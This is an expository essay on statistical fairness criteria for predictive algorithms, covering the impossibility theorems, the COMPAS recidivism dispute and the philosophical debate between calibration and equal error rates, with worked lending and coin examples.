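# Fairness criteria for predictive algorithms: their moral foundations and their tension with accuracy

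## Scores, errors and the competing measures of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when predictive models, and the institutions that act on them, treat people fairly. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, courts to decide which defendants can wait for trial at home, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. The model estimates something nobody can observe yet, and it is often wrong. A fairness criterion is a condition on its estimates or its errors, usually that some rate should be equal for groups such as black and white defendants or male and female applicants. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) lists eleven such criteria, and other writers have proposed more.

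Most of these criteria cannot be satisfied together. The conflict follows from arithmetic, and hardly anyone disputes it, but philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how to choose among the criteria, and some doubt that the statistics are the right thing to look at. Psychologists who studied educational tests had worked out versions of the criteria and the conflict by the early 1970s, and computer scientists rediscovered both in the 2010s.

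### From past records to a decision

A lender that wants to predict default starts with records of past borrowers. Each record lists features of the borrower (income, employment, existing debts) and an outcome, in this case whether the borrower defaulted. The recorded outcome, called the target variable, is often only a stand-in for what the users of the prediction care about. Courts, for example, want to predict crime but have records of arrests. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that predicts the outcome from the features with as little error as possible. Applied to a new applicant, the formula produces a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability of default. About 35 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.35 default, but the score does not show which ones.

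To turn a score into a decision, a lender needs a threshold, the score above which it refuses the loan. The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a default loses the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the most profitable rule is to refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 0.5. If a default loses six times as much, the most profitable threshold falls to one in seven.

A hypothetical lender has two groups of 1,000 loan applicants each. In classification, a "positive" is a person who has the outcome being predicted, here someone who would default. The lender refuses everyone it flags as positive. (Some authors call the good outcome positive instead, which swaps false positives and false negatives.) In group A, 500 applicants would default, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 250 would, a base rate of 25%. The lender's model assigns each applicant one of three scores.

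| Risk score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would default | Group B: applicants | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.35 | 560 | 196 | 80 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 4 | 720 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 250 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses everyone who scores 0.75. In group A, it refuses 300 people who would have defaulted and 100 who would have repaid. In group B, it refuses 150 who would have defaulted and 50 who would have repaid.

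### Three families of measures

The simplest family of measures compares how often the lender flags each group. Statistical parity holds when the lender flags an equal share of each, whatever the base rates. This lender violates it by refusing 40% of group A and 20% of group B. An auditor can check statistical parity without knowing who would have repaid, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) links its place in many legal and professional frameworks to that convenience. But a model that made no mistakes would also violate statistical parity, because it would refuse exactly the people who were going to default, 50% of A and 25% of B.

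Error-rate measures compare people in different groups who have the same outcome. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. The lender refuses 100 of the 500 good borrowers in group A, or 20%, and 50 of the 750 in group B, or 6.7%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, which here means defaulters who get a loan. That rate is 40% in both groups (200 of 500 in A and 100 of 250 in B). Equalized odds holds when both rates are equal across groups. The lender meets only the false negative half of this condition, since a good borrower in A is three times as likely to be refused as one in B.

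*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a version of the same idea that needs no threshold. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and balance for the positive class means the same for people with it. In the example, good borrowers average 0.41 in A and 0.16 in B, while defaulters average 0.59 and 0.52, so the model fails both conditions.

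The remaining family of measures concerns how often people given the same prediction actually have the outcome. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 75% in both groups (300 of 400 and 150 of 200), so a refusal is equally well founded in either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equality on this measure predictive parity. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group and at every score, the share of people with the outcome match the score. Among people who score 0.35, for example, 35% should default in A and 35% in B. The lender's model meets this requirement at all three scores. Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker version, in which the share must be equal across groups but need not match the score.

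Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, though the two look alike. Chouldechova points out that the scores of flagged people may be distributed differently above the threshold in each group. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold to one in seven and also refuses the applicants at 0.35. The score's calibration is unchanged, but now 52% of the people refused in A would have defaulted, against 64% in B.

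| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 67% | 87.5% |
| Share of all applicants misjudged | 30% | 15% |

The last two rows correspond to two more criteria on Hedden's list, equal negative predictive value and equal overall error rates, and the lender fails both.

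The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly predicted to have it. In group A it is 20%, because the 100 good borrowers refused are 20% of the good borrowers. They are also 25% of the people refused, but that is a different measure. Published work uses the wrong denominator surprisingly often. One passage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides by the number of people predicted to have the trait, which would make the rate 25% in both groups and remove the disparity between them.

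### Why the measures conflict

The lender's unequal false positive rates are not a sign of careless modelling. They follow from the other numbers, and the derivation is short.

Positive predictive value (PPV) fixes how many wrong flags come with each right one. At 75% there is one wrong flag for every three right ones, and in general the ratio is (1−PPV)/PPV. The number of right flags depends on how many people have the outcome and how many of them the model catches: in a group of N people with base rate p it is p × N × (1−FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of people without the outcome, (1−p) × N, gives the false positive rate (FPR), and N drops out:

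FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

For group A the three factors are 1, one third and 0.6, which multiply to 20%. For group B only the first factor changes, from 1 to one third, and the result is 6.7%. The first factor is the odds of default in the group, which the lender cannot change by choosing a different model.

Chouldechova uses this identity to prove that when base rates differ, a classifier with equal positive predictive values cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The conflict disappears in two cases. If the base rates are equal, all three factors can match. If the classifier never flags anyone wrongly, PPV is 100%, the middle factor is zero, and so is the false positive rate in every group. The second case allows the classifier to miss some defaulters, though most accounts describe it as perfect prediction. But if it does miss some,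 approved applicants default at different rates in the two groups, so requiring those rates to be equal as well leaves only perfect prediction.

The identity leaves open which measure will differ between the groups. If the lender requires equalized odds at group A's levels, 20% and 40%, it must refuse 150 defaulters and 150 good borrowers in B, 100 more than before, and only half of its refusals in B are justified. If it instead keeps positive predictive value at 75% and lowers A's false positive rate to B's 6.7%, it can catch only 100 of A's 500 defaulters, and A's false negative rate rises to 80%. Moving a common threshold does not solve the problem either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots error rates for a calibrated score with base rates of 50% and 30%, and no threshold closes the gap between the groups.

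Kleinberg and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for scores. They make an assumption favorable to the model, that the exact share of people who have the outcome is known for every combination of features. The model sorts people into bins and assigns each bin a score. The scores can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class all at once only if the features allow perfect prediction, meaning that the share is 0 or 1 for every combination of features, or if the two groups have equal base rates.

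In a calibrated model, the average score in a group equals p, the share of the group that has the outcome. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, then (1−p)x + py = p. This rearranges to x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y), which again contains the odds p/(1−p). Two groups with different odds can therefore have the same x and the same y only if prediction is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. The lender's figures satisfy the equation: in A, 0.41 = 1 × (1 − 0.59), and in B, 0.16 = 1/3 × (1 − 0.52).

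Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates are equal, some scoring meets all three conditions, but the only one certain to do so gives everybody the same score, which is of no use to a lender. They also show that a model can approximately meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, and the smaller the violations, the closer it must be to one of these cases. The same constraint applies however the scores are produced, even if a loan officer estimates risk by instinct.

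Statistical parity also conflicts with the other families. The share of a group that the lender flags is p × (1−FNR) + (1−p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both error rates are equal across groups, the flagged shares match only if the base rates are equal or the model flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which is no better than flagging at random. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the second case with an invented bank that shortlists mortgage applicants. Among experienced workers 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of young workers, and the bank shortlists 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group. It therefore satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds.

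Later work has strengthened these results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with showing that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ, and extends the analysis from particular combinations to every finite checklist of criteria. These theorems rule out equality but reveal little about the size of the gaps, so how much a more accurate model can reduce total unfairness is a separate question.

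### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The company Northpointe sold it to courts. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published an article alleging that the tool was biased against black defendants, although the questionnaire does not ask about race.

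For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high as "higher risk" and, for most of its analysis, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people and found the following among the black and white defendants.

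| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

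Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally predictive for both races, and that the error rates ProPublica had compared were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." A judge sees the score but does not know who will reoffend. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a related argument, independently of the company, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data using the accepted standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests, under which a given score should go with the same outcome in each group. The rearrest rates for white and black defendants were 29% and 35% among those labelled low-risk, 53% and 56% among medium-risk, and 73% and 75% among high-risk. The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender outscored a randomly chosen non-reoffender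 was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants. They argued that a working instrument should produce higher average scores for a group with higher rearrest rates.

Some of their other objections were fair but did not undermine the main finding. They complained that Northpointe had built the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, and that ProPublica had reduced the tool's three risk levels to two. Yet Flores and colleagues computed error rates too and found the same pattern. False positive rates were 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants when medium scores counted as higher risk, and 14% and 5% when only high scores did. The second grouping lowers both rates but widens the ratio between them. Chouldechova also found the imbalance at every cutoff, and found that the scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cutoffs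 in dispute.

Both sides' figures were correct. Given base rates of 51% and 39% and roughly equal predictive values, the error rates could not all have been equal. ProPublica itself reported this that December under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Different base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but its size, and its concentration in false positives, also depended on the score and on the choice of one cutoff for everyone. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the identity splits that ratio into three factors. Black defendants' odds of rearrest were 1.63 times as high, and the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged was 1.38 times as high (72% against 52%). The predictive value was slightly better for black defendants, which reduced the ratio by a factor of 0.85.

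ProPublica replied to Northpointe that a judge who reads the scores may find them unbiased, but a defendant who will not reoffend faces a different risk of a wrong label depending on race. The reply wrongly described 45% as the share of higher-risk black defendants who were misclassified. That share was 37%, against 41% for white defendants. The figures don't establish whether the judge's or the defendant's viewpoint has the better moral claim.

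*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error that neither side had noticed at the time: ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders when it built its two-year sample. Correcting the error lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that started the argument remains. A deeper limitation is that both sides measured reoffending by arrests. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the base rates and every measure that relies on the recorded outcome are distorted.

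The COMPAS scores are more than a decade old, but the dispute over them still shapes how people argue about algorithmic fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats the impossibility theorem as one of the field's most important foundations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more critical. It observes that because the dispute set one statistic against another, many researchers came to assume that some formula must matter to whether an algorithm is fair, often without first explaining what they took fairness to require.

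## The view that fair prediction is calibrated prediction

The statistics that Northpointe and its defenders cited fit the moral view that the most a model can do for people is estimate each person's risk as well as the evidence allows. On this view, the decision-maker should then apply the same threshold to everyone, and a bank that does both treats its applicants fairly even if it refuses good borrowers in one group more often than in another.

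Calibration within groups is especially important in this view, because a common threshold means little if the same score stands for different risks in different groups. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman puts more weight on error rates but grants that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group.

### One threshold for everyone

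The best risk threshold for detaining a defendant before trial or refusing a loan depends on the costs and benefits of the decision. For pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, set the threshold at c/b, where c is the cost of detaining someone and b is the value of preventing a crime.

When those values are the same for everyone, the best threshold is too. A court that uses any other rule could switch to a single threshold, detain fewer people and prevent just as much crime. A court that holds one group to a stricter threshold is therefore practising what economists call taste-based discrimination. It acts as if it had a preference against the group and would accept more detention or more crime to satisfy it.

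Miscalibrated scores can produce the same double standard without anyone intending it. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) imagines that a score of 8 goes with an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants. A judge who does not know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more, and so applies a lower risk threshold to black defendants than to white defendants. Among defendants who score 8, 40% of the black defendants would not have been rearrested, compared with 20% of the white defendants.

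The same reasoning can require a model to use a protected trait. COMPAS scores in Broward County overstated women's risk of reoffending. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women who scored 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men who scored 7 reoffended more than 60% of the time, and a woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Many people who expect a fair model to ignore sex and race will find this part of the view hard to accept.

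Defenders of a single threshold acknowledge that they are assuming errors harm everyone equally. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for detaining those defendants. The justification would be the greater harm of the errors, regardless of base rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a single threshold may be wrong when a decision affects many people besides the one being judged, or when a good is scarce.

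In a rewrite of the 2018 paper under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) go further in this direction and argue that designers should judge an algorithm by its consequences in each setting. Their main example is a college that values both academic preparation and a diverse student body. They prove that common fairness criteria almost always commit such a college to a policy that does worse on both counts than some alternative.

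### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden uses a process of elimination to defend calibration. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he looks for an obviously fair predictor and checks which of the eleven listed measures it can violate. Any measure that a fair predictor can violate is not a requirement of fairness.

In the coin example, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the risk score and predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. In the simplest case, the coins with a given label land heads in exactly that proportion.

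| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 coins of 0.75, of which 9 land heads | 10 coins of 0.6, of which 6 land heads |
| Predicted tails | 8 coins of 0.125, of which 1 lands heads | 10 coins of 0.4, of which 4 land heads |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
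| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Statistical parity also fails, since the predictor flags 12 people in room A and 10 in room B. The other six measures fail too, and only calibration within groups is satisfied. Yet it is hard to see how the predictor could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Its predictions depend on the one feature that matters and not on the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

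Measures can fail even when base rates are equal, as they are in this example. The impossibility theorems had suggested that unequal base rates caused the failures. Hedden's stronger conclusion is that if the predictor is perfectly fair, violating the ten measures is not even slightly unfair in itself, though it may still be evidence that something else is wrong. Attaching prizes or penalties to the predictions would not change this.

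Hedden gives another argument for calibration, since surviving one example is only weak support. If the same score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, anyone using it would have to interpret it differently depending on the person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. This argument supports only the weaker version of calibration that Chouldechova uses. Also requiring the share of people with the predicted outcome to match the score is a matter of accuracy.

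In a variation on the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in room B a 0.3 chance. Only a predictor that scores people by their room is calibrated in both rooms. Calibration then conflicts with blindness to group membership, and Hedden is inclined to give up blindness.

### People far from the threshold

Room B has more errors because its coins all have a chance of heads close to 0.5, while most of room A's are easy to predict. Economists call the general problem infra-marginality. Marginal people are those whose risk is right at the threshold, and a single threshold treats them the same in every group. But an error rate averages over everyone, including people whose risk is far from the threshold.

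The hypothetical lender refuses 100 of the 500 good borrowers in group A. Suppose another 1,000 people from group A apply, all with a score of 0.10. The lender approves them, and 900 repay. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20% to about 7%, almost the same as group B's, even though the lender has not changed its decision on any of the original applicants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a policy that arguably harms black people could lower the false positive rate for black defendants. If prosecutors began charging black people with minor drug offences, and courts released these low-risk defendants before trial, the rate would fall.

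They also estimate which thresholds would equalise false positive rates in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They assume that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes the best single threshold a 25% risk. On that assumption, the best way to equalise the rates is to detain black defendants whose risk is above 31% and white defendants whose risk is above 17%, so a white defendant with a 20% risk would be detained and a black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. (One sentence in the paper swaps the 31% and 17% thresholds, as its next few sentences make clear.)

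Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups lose from this. Courts jail white defendants who should be free, and black communities suffer most of the extra crime because most violence is between people who know each other. The second part of the argument is less secure than the first because it assumes that detention harms both groups equally. If Long is right to doubt that, a higher threshold for black defendants might be correct for a different reason.

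Worse predictions can also lower a false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model that had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white defendants, even though it ranked black defendants slightly more accurately. The chance that a random reoffender outscored a random non-reoffender was 0.76 among black defendants and 0.75 among white defendants. They then blurred the black defendants' scores by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only when the figure for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. By then, which black defendants were detained depended largely on chance rather than risk.

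*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from single-threshold fairness and proves, conversely, that more accurate classifiers depart less, within a margin. On this view of fairness, making a classifier more accurate therefore usually makes it fairer.

### Who can complain about unequal errors

Infra-marginality explains why error rates differ, and Long argues that the people who suffer the errors have no legitimate complaint about the difference. Long's example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So two of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B by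 mistake (10%), compared with four of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

But Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the teacher would have read the same paper by the same standard. Long generalises that a higher false positive rate in a person's group gives that person no reason to prefer another group. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness, so the difference does not make the procedure unfair. Filbert would even have reason to prefer section 2 if the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which only 75% were correct, although section 2's false positive rate would still be higher (40% against 15%).

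The argument works because the teacher ignores sections, so the gap between 10% and 40% must come from the papers. The A papers in section 2 looked more like B papers. This matters little for course sections, but when the groups are races and the evidence is criminal records, it is natural to ask why the records of harmless people in one group look so much worse. Long's argument about procedure does not explain this.

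Long also considers a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for black applicants, so some of them would get nothing while white applicants with the same risk received cash. Equalising these rates seems to help black defendants in the COMPAS case only because being labelled high risk is a disadvantage there.

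Long suspects that the appeal of equal false positive rates comes from cases without uncertainty. If the organiser of a caving trip knows that 150 people are short enough to go but must leave out 30, each should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out, and giving men worse odds would be plainly unfair. A judge does not know which defendants are harmless, so she cannot give them equal odds in this way.

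The same style of argument can be used against calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are qualified. The error rates are 10% for both sexes, but the committee's approval is much better evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is.

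Few people would call this committee biased against men. The standard test for bias in hiring is to send employers identical applications under male and female names, and the committee would pass it. A rejected man cannot say that he would have done better as a woman, so by Long's reasoning he has no complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that the two settings do not differ in this respect. He considers whether the differences between humans and algorithms, benefits and punishments, or private employers and the state are relevant, and finds none convincing. He tentatively proposes that poor calibration is not unfair when it results from differing base rates. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) adds that equal error rates may not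 be the right criterion either.

Defenders of calibration can partly answer this objection, because their view never required yes-or-no verdicts like the committee's to be equally reliable in every group. Such verdicts are not equally reliable in Hedden's rooms, and Corbett-Davies and Goel reject the requirement for the same reason they reject equal error rates. The committee's figures could even come from a calibrated score with a single cutoff of, say, 20%, if most of the approved men are strong candidates and most of the approved women are borderline.

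The reply fails if the verdict is the only information available. The committee is then like someone predicting unlabelled coins, and it can calibrate its estimates only by counting being male in an applicant's favour. Anyone who prefers calibration to blindness has to accept that or explain why hiring is different.

### Calibrated scores that ignore information

A model can be calibrated and still treat people badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants, most of whom live in zip codes with high default rates. Within each zip code, black and white applicants default equally often. If the bank scores people by zip code and ignores their income and credit history, its scores are calibrated for both races. Yet it can use those scores to refuse nearly every black applicant, including the creditworthy ones. Redlining, the illegal practice of refusing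 loans to whole neighbourhoods, worked similarly.

The hypothetical lender could do this more crudely by giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.25. Those are the groups' base rates, so the scores are calibrated. With a threshold of 0.4, the lender would refuse all of group A and none of group B.

None of calibration's main defenders thinks it is enough by itself. Long distinguishes between imposing as little risk of error as possible and distributing that risk proportionally. A calibrated model can distribute risk proportionally while still imposing more of it than necessary. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, so minimizing risk by using the evidence well is probably harder. It is also a vaguer requirement, because collecting better data costs money and sometimes intrudes on privacy, and calibration doesn't determine how much a lender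 should collect.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks that calibration demands too much in some cases and that its weaker version demands too little in others. His alternative, base rate tracking, requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, he holds that weak calibration is not sufficient for fairness and that base rate tracking is at least necessary.

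The lender example shows why weak calibration is not enough. If the lender relabels its scores of 0.75 as 0.95 and its scores of 0.10 as 0.01, weak calibration still holds, but the gap between the groups' average scores grows from 25 points to 35, which exaggerates the real difference. Full calibration within groups rules this out, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration.

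Eva argues that calibration demands too much, using the example of an insurer that scores drivers by credit history alone, giving 5% for good credit and 10% for bad. Old drivers have a true risk of 2.5% if their credit is good and 5% if it is bad. Young drivers have a true risk of 3.75% whatever their credit. If the four groups defined by age and credit are the same size, old and young drivers have the same base rate and the same average score. A score of 5% is too harsh on old drivers relative to young ones, and a score of 10% is too lenient. Eva argues that these errors cancel out, so the insurer is not unfair to either age group.

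Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that an old driver with good credit gains nothing when the insurer is lenient with somebody else. The insurer also divides young drivers by a feature that predicts nothing about them. These are good objections to treating base rate tracking as a complete test, though it can still detect when a model exaggerates group differences. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, has since connected base rate tracking to individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar predictions.

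Stewart and colleagues show that base rate tracking, though weaker than calibration, is also incompatible with equalized odds (equal error rates) except in trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) presents another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds in some nontrivial cases.

### What a score means for one person

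Hu mainly disputes the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a model calibrated by race may not be calibrated by sex. In Hu's invented example, eight equally large groups all receive a score of 8, which is meant to indicate an 80% risk. The table shows how many people in each group actually have the outcome.

| People who score 8 | Male | Female |
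|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The share is 80% for black people, for white people and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the share is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if she is classed as white, 67.5% if she is classed as a woman, and 70% if she is classed by age, race and sex together. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, and they have no agreed solution. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right class for her, and nobody has shown that it is.

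Requiring calibration in more groups helps only partly. Computer scientists have developed multicalibration, which requires calibration in a large collection of overlapping groups. But only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up the risk directly and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

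One possible reply is that calibration only concerns groups, meaning that a score of 8 means the same on average for women as for men. Hu finds this much less valuable, since judges make decisions about individuals. Another reply, Hedden's own, is that calibration protects people from unfairness *in virtue of* their group membership. Hu answers that a model combines many features and does not first classify Emily as a woman or as a white person, so a group statistic cannot show that she got a bad score because she belongs to one group and not another.

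The objection seriously weakens the claim that scores "mean the same thing", but it does less to weaken the argument for a single threshold. If a judge can see that a score overstates women's risk, the judge has a reason to correct it, whether or not sex settles any individual's risk. Hu allows that calibration can be used to look for such problems. But defenders of calibration must give up the idea that a model estimates a risk each person simply has, because the estimate is relative to the features that somebody chose to record.

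### From coins to people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's argument is valid but deny that it applies to most systems in use. Hertweck (2023), summarizing the paper, explains that an observer can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A bank cannot watch one applicant take out a thousand loans, so it predicts from the records of similar people. This different kind of prediction may be justified, for instance to prevent a greater harm, but equal error rates might be necessary to make it fair.

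Hedden had anticipated part of this with a second example, which randomly assigns real people to two rooms and uses a calibrated model to predict loan default or reoffending. The model may again fail every measure except calibration without being unfair to anyone because of their room, even if injustice shaped the features it uses. The model could have learned from any number of other people's records, so the source of the data does not seem to matter.

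The more important difference is that race affects people's income and criminal records, whereas the room they are in does not. Hedden acknowledges this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not necessary for fairness, and that background injustice is often better corrected outside the model. The logic is sound, but it refutes only the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. Someone could still hold that fairness requires them between groups with a history of oppression.

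Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that no single example can establish either calibration or equal error rates as a general requirement of fairness. They use Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of wrongful discrimination, which typically requires that a practice leave members of a group worse off relative to others. In one of their cases, a recommendation system's scores are not calibrated between groups, and members of one group can expect to do worse as a result, so the system discriminates against them. In the other, a decision-maker also uses uncalibrated scores, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off.

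## The view that errors must not fall harder on one group

The hypothetical lender refuses good borrowers in group A three times as often as good borrowers in group B, so the good borrowers it refuses in group A seem to have a complaint. ProPublica made the same complaint on behalf of black defendants who did not reoffend, and evidence that the COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated does not address it.

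Loi, Herlitz and Heidari state the complaint as a principle in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have equal prospects under it. In lending, such a feature might be whether a person repays or defaults.

Long's case of Filbert, the student with the wrongly graded paper, was meant to show that nobody can make this complaint, since Filbert would have got the same grade in the other section. Whether the case is convincing depends on what the complainant holds fixed. A good borrower who keeps the same file gains nothing by moving to group B, because the lender reads all files alike. But a borrower who hasn't seen the file, and knows only "I would repay", would much rather be in B, where reliable people usually have good files. Patty and Penn (2023) connect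 equal error rates with envy-freeness, the economists' condition that nobody would prefer another person's position to their own. Long counts the file as part of the person, while defenders of equal error rates tend to count it as luck and give several reasons why an institution should take responsibility for that luck.

### How heavily each error counts

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman starts from the difference between belief and action. What we should believe depends on the evidence, but what we should do also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. After a bat got into a family's house, a doctor recommended rabies shots for the baby even though infection was very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. Hellman thinks calibration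 mainly concerns belief, which makes it a poor test of how an institution treats people. Loi and Heitz disagree, since the recommendation system in their example harms one group because its scores are not calibrated.

An institution should balance false positives against false negatives according to how much harm each does. Airport screeners search many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, whereas the jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Hellman observes that an institution can express this balance as a required level of confidence or as a ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court would obviously be discriminating if it convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Hellman argues that applying different error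 ratios to the two groups would also be discrimination.

COMPAS's false positives outnumbered its false negatives among black defendants, and the reverse was true among white defendants, so it seems to, in Hellman's phrase, "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

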